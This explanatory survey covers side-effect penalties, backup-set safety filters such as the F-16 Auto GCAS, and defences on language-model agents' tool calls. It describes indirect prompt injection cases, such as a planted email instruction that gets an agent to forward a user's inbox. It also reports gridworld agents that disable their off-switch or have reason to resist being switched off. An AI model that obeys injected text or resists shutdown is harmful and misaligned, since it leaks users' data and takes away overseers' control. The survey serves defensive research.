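Solving a game over every state soon becomes impractical. A *gridworld* is a simple test environment in which agents move between the squares of a board. Burns and Tang (2022), in *Detecting danger in gridworlds using Gromov's Link Condition*, calculate that 50 agents in a 10-by-10 gridworld have about 10²⁹ possible arrangements. They find that a program can use the geometry of these arrangements to detect some possible collisions without examining every arrangement.

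Each arrangement can be drawn as a point, with a line between any two that differ by one move. If two agents can move without getting in each other's way, the order of their moves doesn't matter, and the four arrangements form a square, which Burns and Tang fill in. They do the same when a single agent can walk around a block of four squares, and they fill in cubes for larger combinations of moves. *Gromov's link condition* tests whether a corner of the resulting shape is missing a piece. It requires that if every two moves in a group fit together, the whole group does too.

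Suppose one agent is in the bottom-left square and another is one column to the right and two rows up. The first agent can step right or up, and the other can step down. Any two of these moves can be combined, but all three cannot, because the first agent would go right and then up into the square the other agent has just entered. The shape therefore has a defect at this arrangement.

Burns and Tang proved that such defects occur only when two agents are a chess knight's move or two diagonal steps apart, so an agent has to look only four moves away to find them. The two had first hoped to prove that there were no defects, according to *Enter the Gridworld*, an account from OIST, the Okinawa institute where Burns did the work. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later published the result.

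The defects don't mark every possible collision. For example, two agents in the same row with one empty square between them can collide by both stepping into it. Those two moves already conflict as a pair, so the corner has no missing piece, and a program has to check for this case separately. The proof covers only gridworlds that contain agents and no other objects, and Burns and Tang warn against hasty use in the real world. There seems to have been little follow-up in 2025 or 2026.

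### Relative reachability

Any designer would think to list collisions as a harm, but many other harms are easy to forget. A robot that has to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way if nobody has told it not to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that would cover such side effects without a list. They could not simply forbid irreversible actions, because an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Instead, at each step the agent receives

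*r* − β*d*(*s*; *s*′)

where *r* is the reward for the task, β is a weight and *d* measures how far the present state *s* departs from a *baseline* state *s*′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. A large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, while the time saved by walking through the vase does not.

*Relative reachability* measures the departure by the states that the agent can no longer reach:

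*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* states *x*. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. Another version reduces *R* for states that take longer to reach.

For example, suppose an agent starts in the first square of a five-square corridor, with a box in the third. The agent can push the box to the right but can't pull it back. The agent is always to the left of the box, so there are 10 possible states, and it can reach 9 of them from the start. If it pushes the box one square, it can reach only 7, so the penalty is 2/10. If it pushes the box to the end, it can reach only 4, and the penalty is 5/10. A simpler penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state would be 1 in both cases, so the agent would have no reason to stop after the first push.

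Krakovna and colleagues tested this difference in a gridworld where an agent taking the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner. If it takes a slightly longer path, it leaves the box where it can still move it. Agents with the simpler penalty took the short path, and those with relative reachability took the longer one.

The choice of baseline, the state against which side effects are measured, also matters. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer would irreversibly change the world by eating it. Using the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted solves this but causes a different problem. In an example where the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks, the agent collects the reward and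 then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, avoided the vase problem by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Krakovna and colleagues later adopted a version of this *stepwise* baseline, and their agents stopped putting the vase back.

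Turner and colleagues also replaced reachable states with achievable goals. The designer chooses several auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns how much of each it could still collect. The total reward becomes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward of type *i* that the agent could collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the agent in the corridor has three auxiliary goals, to leave the box in the third, fourth or fifth square, each worth 1 whenever it is achieved. The agent can achieve any of them before it pushes the box, but one push puts the first out of reach, so the penalty is λ/3. This is about 0.22 at the setting Turner and colleagues used, λ = 0.67. If its task is worth 1, the agent will take another route if there is one and otherwise push the box.

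The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to keep an agent from pushing a crate into a corner. They reason that breaking something interferes with many goals at once, including the one the designer forgot to specify.

Some side-effect measures penalise gains in an agent's ability to collect rewards as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch keeps that ability, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. The comparison with doing nothing also has to cover more than one step. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step's delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.996. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If the agent can still disable the switch one step later, waiting loses only 1, so the penalty for disabling it now is tiny. If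 the calculation instead assumes that the agent goes on doing nothing until someone switches it off, the penalty is close to 250.

Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five gridworlds:

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
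| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

This comparison tested relative reachability with the older baseline and a penalty for losses only. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalty instead. The table is therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for using goals instead of states.

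### Larger environments

Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in small worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game with billions of states in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent might earn rewards for creating grey cells, but its reward includes no penalty for disturbing the green patterns. *SafeLife 1.0* concluded that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

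In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation in the game SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. They produced this reward by training a neural network to compress images of the game into one number. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed the game's green patterns, and compared it with an agent trained the same way without a penalty.

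| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state reduced side effects in two of the tasks, but the agent also earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered around and usually earned no reward.

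These results show that the method can work in a world far too big to enumerate, but they don't show exactly why. In the small gridworlds, agents with more auxiliary rewards caused fewer side effects, but in *SafeLife*, using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues.

### Objections to side-effect penalties

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is a poor baseline for tasks such as driving on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so an agent judged against that baseline incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest "follow the road" as a better baseline, but designers would then need to find a suitable default for every task.

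The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to clean up. Suppose an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and wind from the open door will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a paper from Krakovna's group, instead proposes rewarding the agent for remaining able to do other tasks. According to Lindner and colleagues, the group would let the agent undo its effects, but would keep rewarding it for the finished result so that it doesn't undo its task as well. Lindner and colleagues reply that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since it would lose those rewards.

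Some serious harms leave the agent's options open. If an agent turns off the heating in someone's house overnight and can turn it back on in the morning, the simplest version of relative reachability gives no penalty, even though the person spends the night in the cold. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, not those of the people the agent's actions affect. It proposes protecting those people as a constraint that takes priority over the agent's task.

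A designer could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value, or give more weight to important states, but Lindner and colleagues note that this brings back the original problem of specifying what matters. They describe a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. The penalty may favor a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No weight on the penalty solves this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still allows the toxic waste.

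The penalties can also discourage useful actions. A penalty on all change would deter the same plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so. Penalising only losses would help, but Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with such a penalty disabled their off-switch when losses were measured against what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Agents with a penalty on all change left the switch alone. The designer therefore has to give up some beneficial changes to keep the agent easy to switch off.

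The weight λ is also hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and left it unable to achieve any auxiliary goal. They suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warned that if the weight is lowered in fixed steps, the agent might go straight from doing nothing to being unsafe.

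### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust this weight while the agent runs. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker language models, which act as overseers. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious default. After each step, the weight changes by

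η(*l* − α)

where *l* is the harm just observed, between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept and η sets the size of the change. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.15, one full violation raises the weight by 0.085 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.015. The weight therefore stays level on average when 15% of steps cause a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate can't exceed the target, provided the default is always harmless and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it.

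Overman and Bayati tested their method in a text adventure whose choices are labeled for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Over ten runs of 100 steps each, an agent without a penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. This is a drop in violations of about 41%, though Overman and Bayati describe it as a halving. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5, slightly more than the 35.0 earned by always taking the most harmless choice. The method also kept violations near the target in a coding test in which some of the agent's proposed changes were deliberately harmful.

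Like a constrained Markov decision process, this method limits a rate. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because the weight rises only after something has gone wrong. The method also depends on someone observing the harm, which may not be possible until long after the action.

Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a precedent for declaring in advance how far each of an agent's tool calls can be undone. These declarations require no calculation over states or goals.

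## Safety defined by a way back, 2021 to 2026

Relative reachability compares all the states an agent can still reach. To avoid a crash, an aircraft only has to reach one kind of state, such as level flight well above the ground, but it needs a manoeuvre that will get it there. The *backup-set method* uses such a manoeuvre to test whether the present state is safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues used the method on a modified F-16 fighter to stop a pilot from breaking limits on altitude, position and g-force. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), their paper, credits the method to a 2020 paper by Gurriet, Mote and colleagues.

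### The implicit safe set

The designer first chooses a *backup set*, which is a small set of states known to be safe, and a recovery action that keeps the agent there. For the car approaching a wall, the backup set could be standing still short of the wall, and the recovery action is full braking. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives examples for vehicles that can't just stop. An aeroplane can fly in a safe circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

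To judge a state, a computer simulates the recovery action from that state for a fixed time *T*. The state passes if the simulated agent breaks no limit on the way and is in the backup set at the end. As a formula, this is

*H*(*x*) = min{*s*(φ(*T*, *x*)), min over times *t* from 0 to *T* of *g*(φ(*t*, *x*))}

Here φ(*t*, *x*) is the state the recovery reaches after time *t* if it starts from *x*. The function *g* is the distance from breaking a limit, and *s* is negative only outside the backup set. The *implicit safe set* contains every state where *H* is at least zero. It is implicit because nobody writes down its boundary.

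The car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s stops after 2.5 seconds with 5 m to spare, so it passes if *T* is 3 seconds. If *T* is 2 seconds, the car is still moving at 4 m/s when the simulation ends, so it fails even though it could have stopped in time. A horizon that is too short therefore makes this test too cautious. The one-second Hamilton-Jacobi calculation was too lenient because it did not require the car to end up anywhere safe.

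The implicit safe set is invariant under the recovery action. If a state passes the test and the agent carries out the recovery for a tenth of a second, the rest of the simulated path still breaks no limit and reaches the backup set. A simulation from the new state runs a tenth of a second past the end of the old one, but the agent is in the backup set by then and the recovery keeps it there, so the new state passes too.

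Simulating a recovery avoids the huge grids of the Hamilton-Jacobi method. Singletary and colleagues' aircraft model has eight variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10¹⁶ points. Simulating one 30-second recovery at 100 steps per second takes 3,000 steps. If the surroundings change, the computer can use the new data in its next simulation instead of recalculating the whole set.

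The test checks only the chosen recovery, so it can fail an agent that could escape another way. If the designer chooses gentle braking at 4 m/s² as the recovery, the car at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop and fails the test at 30 m, even if harder braking would stop it in time. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) therefore looks for combinations of backup set and recovery that give a larger safe set. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) allows one manoeuvre to bring the agent to the backup set and a different one to keep it there.

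The simulation can also be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a longer simulation can reach the backup set from further away, but is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model. Engineers can shorten the simulation by computing a larger backup set in advance, but this is harder. The computer also checks the path only at separate instants. An aircraft at 200 m/s travels 20 m between checks a tenth of a second apart, so the checks could miss the top of a narrow ridge. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) allows for disturbances by subtracting an extra margin from the simulated distance to each limit.

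### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The simplest filter leaves the agent in full control until the recovery is about to become impossible, then switches to the recovery. Engineers call this a *Simplex architecture*. The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually because they have passed out in a hard turn or become disoriented. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

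Air Force Magazine describes how the system works. The pilot loads a terrain map before takeoff, and the aircraft locates itself on the map with satellite and inertial navigation. The computer constantly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path is about to meet the terrain, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre.

The designers measured the margin as the time left before a recovery would only just clear the ground. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers concluded that an alert pilot would act with at least about 1.5 seconds left. AFRL's programme manager, Amy Burns, told Air Force Magazine that the system activates with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. At 650 knots, an aircraft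 travels about 80 to 270 m in that time.

Earlier systems left more room than Auto GCAS, and they had failed. The F-16 already had six warning systems, and Burns said the accident rate had not changed. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to warnings, and warnings that came too early annoyed conscious pilots, who ignored them or switched them off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off too. The system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. A larger margin would have made each recovery safer, but more pilots might have turned the system off and lost its protection.

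In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) reports that the automatic recovery began at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots. Hobbs and colleagues write that the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

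Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy is also about to install it on two of its jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

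A count of saves doesn't show how often the system fails. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Still, the saves are better evidence than most safety filters have, because they happened during ordinary flights, not tests.

Switching works well in rare emergencies, but less well when an agent has to operate close to a limit. If the filter returns control as soon as the state is safe again, a pilot who keeps pushing toward the limit will make it switch on and off repeatedly. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, but holding it would be just as disruptive for a pilot who wanted to fly along the edge of restricted airspace.

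### The blended filter

Singletary and colleagues mix the two commands instead of switching between them:

*u* = (1 − λ)*u*₀ + λ*u*ᵣ, where λ = *e*^(−β*H*)

Here *u*₀ is the pilot's command, *u*ᵣ is the recovery command and λ is the recovery command's share of control. λ is close to 0 when the margin *H* is large, rises as the margin shrinks, and is 1 at the edge of the safe set or beyond it. The constant β determines how late and how suddenly λ rises.

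For the car, *H* can again be the length of road left after full braking. The table shows how hard each kind of filter brakes when the driver wants to hold a steady speed, with β set to 0.2 per metre.

| Margin to the edge of the safe set | Recovery's share of control | Braking with a blended filter | Braking with a switching filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2% | 0.1 m/s² | None |
| 10 m | 14% | 1.1 m/s² | None |
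| 5 m | 37% | 2.9 m/s² | None |
| 1 m | 82% | 6.5 m/s² | None |
| 0 m | 100% | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

The proof that the agent stays in the safe set follows almost directly from the last row, because the recovery has full control at the edge of the set and the set is invariant under the recovery.

Blending also avoids two difficulties with control barrier functions. A barrier function can require more braking than the car can produce, but a blend of two commands within the brakes' limits always stays within them. Blending needs only the value of *H*, whereas a barrier-function filter also needs its slope, which means calculating how the whole simulated path would shift if each state variable changed slightly. Singletary and colleagues found that this calculation scales poorly to models as large as an aircraft's.

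One disadvantage is that λ depends on the state and not on the requested command. Suppose the car has 5 m to spare and the driver is already braking at 6 m/s². The barrier-function filter with α(*h*) = *h* would leave this command unchanged because it is just enough, but the blended filter raises it to 6.7 m/s².

### Flight tests on a modified F-16

Singletary and colleagues had already used the method to stop a drone flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence. In September 2024, they tested it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force uses to try out new flight software. Over five flights and 14 scenarios, a human pilot tried to break the limits. As far as Singletary and colleagues know, no one had flown a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-sized aeroplane before.

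The recovery was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a fence without crossing a floor or ceiling. In a level turn at speed *v* and bank angle φ, the aircraft pulls 1/cos φ in *g* and follows a circle of radius *v*²/(*g* tan φ). At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, it pulls 2 g and the radius is about 2.4 km. An aircraft flying straight at the fence has to start turning at least that far away. Banking at 75 degrees would more than halve the distance, but the aircraft would pull 3.9 g, almost the 4 g limit used in the tests to protect the pilot.

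| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G-force between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | G-force went slightly past the limits |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then dive through the floor | Aircraft stayed between them but bobbed up and down near the floor |
| Virtual fence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll toward it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned and flew alongside the fence |
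| Fence and floor | Approached both at once with the nose about 5 degrees down | Aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and crossed neither |
| Fence, floor and g-force | Tried repeatedly to break them for 10 minutes | Aircraft crossed neither boundary, but g-force again went slightly past its limits |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes. In the altitude test, λ stayed below 1, so the aircraft never used up its margin and the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot tried to roll into the fence, λ was close to 1, and the pilot's commands had little effect.

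The filter limited only the commanded g-force, because in the model the actual g-force approaches the command gradually and never overshoots it. On the real aircraft, it overshot by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues suggest using a more detailed model or adding an extra margin. For example, if the overshoot were at most 0.3 g, limiting the command to 3.7 g would keep the pilot within 4 g.

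The aircraft bobbed because the pilot and the recovery shared control. When the aircraft neared the floor, the recovery pushed it up, which increased the margin and gave the pilot enough control to push it down again. Giving the recovery a larger share near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the testers wanted the pilot to keep some authority. The filter also began to intervene further from the floor than necessary, which Singletary and colleagues hope to fix with a better recovery or a different blending function.

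The floor was an imaginary line more than 5 km up, so crossing it would not have hurt anyone. This was a sensible way to test a new filter, but it means the blended filter, unlike Auto GCAS, has not yet had to prevent a real crash.

### When the recovery does not work

The guarantee holds only if the model predicts the recovery accurately, the recovery works from the present state, and the agent starts it in time. The model in the flight tests treated the aircraft as a point, ignored the wind and did not predict changes in speed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and an aircraft that is too slow may be unable to make the tight level turn that the simulation assumes. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle of the wings to the airflow to prevent this.

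Auto GCAS does not act in such states. It stays inactive if the aircraft is flying too slowly, if the wings meet the air at too steep an angle, or if a system it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that faulty navigation data could otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. These rules prevent the system from causing a crash, but they also remove its protection in some of the situations where a pilot most needs it. The Aviationist adds that the system can't move the throttle. It may not be able to save an unconscious pilot who has left the engine at full thrust if pulling out of the dive requires less power.

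Any delay in starting the recovery uses up some of the margin, as a driver's reaction time does. The computer therefore has to simulate the recovery from where the agent will be when the recovery starts, not from where it is now.

Other agents can also block the way back. A sudden pull-up may put an F-16 in the path of another aircraft, so AFRL's system for avoiding mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres and coordinates them with the other aircraft over a data link. AFRL reported that a combined system for avoiding ground and mid-air collisions had passed its flight tests in 2017 but could not enter service without a suitable data link. Whether an agent can undo an action in software may likewise depend on what other people and programs have done since.

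## Rules on the tool calls of language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to limit language-model agents by checking each action before it happens. An F-16's computer can simulate a pull-up because it has a model of how the aircraft moves, but a language-model agent rarely has a comparable model of the programs and people its actions affect.

### Tool calls as actions

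A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*. A tool is ordinary software, such as a function that sends an email or queries a database. A call consists of the tool's name and its *arguments*, the values the tool needs, such as a recipient and a message. The model writes the call as text, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result to the model. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces rules on tool calls because all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through them. A program can also check a name and some arguments much more easily than a model's reasoning.

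The text of a call does not determine its effect. Suppose an agent is clearing out a hotel's old records and runs this query:

`DELETE FROM bookings WHERE date < '2026-01-01'`

The query does not contain the facts that determine how much harm it can do. On a test copy of the database, it is harmless. On the live database, it deletes last year's bookings, as the hotel wanted, if dates start with the year. But some databases store dates as text with the day first, such as 15-03-2027, and compare them character by character. "15-03-2027" then comes before "2026-01-01", because 1 comes before 2. The query deletes every booking for the first 20 days of any month, including future bookings. Whether the hotel can recover them depends on its backups.

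Agents can make such mistakes on their own, but most of the research concerns attacks. In *indirect prompt injection*, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list received by email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent forwards the inbox and then posts the summary, so the user may never notice the attack.

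Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks where they can insert malicious instructions. They report both how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed, because a defence that blocked every tool call would stop every attack but also keep the agent from completing any task.

### Combinations of abilities

In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three abilities in one agent:

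- access to private data
- exposure to text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

An attacker can use an agent to steal data if the agent can read private files, read web pages written by strangers, and send data out. The attacker puts an instruction on a web page, and the agent can then read it, find the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft. For example, an agent that cannot send anything out can safely read both private files and strangers' web pages.

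This rule does not depend on recognising a malicious instruction, so an attacker can't get around it with clever wording. However, it rules out a lot of useful work, such as answering email, which requires a private mailbox, messages from strangers and permission to reply. It also addresses only theft, so an agent with no outside communication could still delete the hotel's bookings on an attacker's instructions.

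### Sandboxes and permissions

Willison's rule is a special case of *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The usual way to enforce this is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach.

Internet access was off by default in Codex, OpenAI's cloud-based coding agent, when Willison described its settings in June 2025. Users who turned it on could restrict the agent to a list of websites and to the request types GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally only fetch information. OpenAI's documentation illustrated the danger of internet access with a bug report that includes an instruction to run a shell command. The command sends the latest code change to an outside website, which could leak a trade secret unless the code is already public.

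The default setting would stop this command, and so would the limit on request types, because the command uses POST. The list of websites is weaker protection. Willison noted that OpenAI's preset list contained 71 websites for downloading software packages, any of which might offer a way to leak data. Even a GET request can carry stolen data in its URL.

A sandbox also allows harmful uses of a permitted channel along with legitimate ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send sensitive data in a plausible message.

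Many coding agents also ask the user before taking certain actions. Shi and colleagues argue that asking about every call would take too much effort for the agent to be useful. People may also stop reading the requests, much as F-16 pilots ignored warnings that came too early. According to Willison, in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode the agent asks for permission less often, so safety depends more on automatic checks and on what the agent can access.

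### Rules with triggers and checks

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, presented a small language for writing such checks. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. One of their examples concerns a simulated household robot that has filled a mug with water. Its next action is `pour`, which is harmless over a houseplant and destructive over a laptop:

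```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the condition refers to a list of things that can safely get wet. Instead of making the agent stop, a rule can make it ask the user, take a substitute action or reconsider. The checks take milliseconds.

Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the same kinds of hazard, so the result shows that the language can express such rules, but not that designers would think of the right ones beforehand.

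A coding agent received 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds and tried to run 422 programs in response. The rules flagged 333 of them. Two kinds of instruction asked for specific bugs that the agent's code did not contain. Without those two kinds, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The rules caught only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run. Human reviewers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless.

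Writing rules by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them from examples. These rules caught 87% of the risky code but only 71% of the robot's hazards.

### Policies for each task

A fixed rule about email is too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. An agent that has to email Alice needs the email tool, while an agent that only has to summarise messages doesn't. Progent therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. The policy lists the permitted calls and blocks everything else. In the to-do list example, it eventually contains this rule:

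`allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"`

At first, the policy permits only a search for Alice's email. After the agent reads the to-do list, the model proposes adding the tools for reading recent emails and posting to Slack. When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model limits the Slack rule to that recipient. Progent blocks the attempt to forward the inbox because no rule permits sending email.

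The model that updates the policy may itself read the attacker's text, so Progent doesn't trust its updates. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the present policy permits and *A*(*P*′) the set under the proposed one, an update takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

meaning that the new policy permits nothing that the old one blocked. An *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, performs this check. Any other update needs approval. In the tests, only 6% of updates did.

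With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Every policy update was approved automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

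Progent's mathematical guarantee ensures only that the set of permitted actions can't grow without approval, not that the actions in the set are safe. If the task requires a bank transfer to a certain account, the policy may also allow a transfer of the wrong amount. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the access the task needs. For example, a seller might use a web page to get a shopping agent to choose the seller's product over a better one.

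### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2025, tries to prevent an attacker's text from affecting the choice of actions at all. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to perform the task. The other extracts facts from emails and web pages but can't call tools. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the program, though it can change a fact that the program uses.

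A changed fact can still do harm. If the program looks up Bob's address in a chat and then sends Bob a message, an attacker can plant a different address. CaMeL therefore attaches two labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A policy checks these labels before each call. Nikolaou and colleagues give one for changing a password, which in simplified form is

`allow update_password only if trusted(password)`

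This policy blocks any password that came from an email or a web page, even a genuine email, without checking whether the password is bad. Similarly, a rule against sending messages to untrusted addresses blocks the message even when the user wants the agent to find Bob's address in the chat.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks, using Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49. In at least 22 of the others, the model's program ran but did not do what the user wanted. A better model could probably complete more of these. In most of the remaining 26, CaMeL's policies blocked the task. A better model would help less here, because the task may require data that the policy treats as untrusted.

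Writing the whole program in advance is also difficult. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that the model has to write code to process tool results before seeing any, so it needs a description of the format each tool returns. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the program has to cover every window and dialogue box that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that on 17 such tasks, CaMeL raised the models' output from about 13,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) to 456,000. The increase is much smaller for ordinary tool calls. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

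In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared several defences on 15 publicly downloadable models, 13 of them small. They also tested their own design, CapLite, in which the agent's model writes no policy or program. Before reading any data, the model must commit to a list of tool calls that change something. Ordinary code then permits such a call only if every recipient, amount and destination appears in the user's request.

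| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

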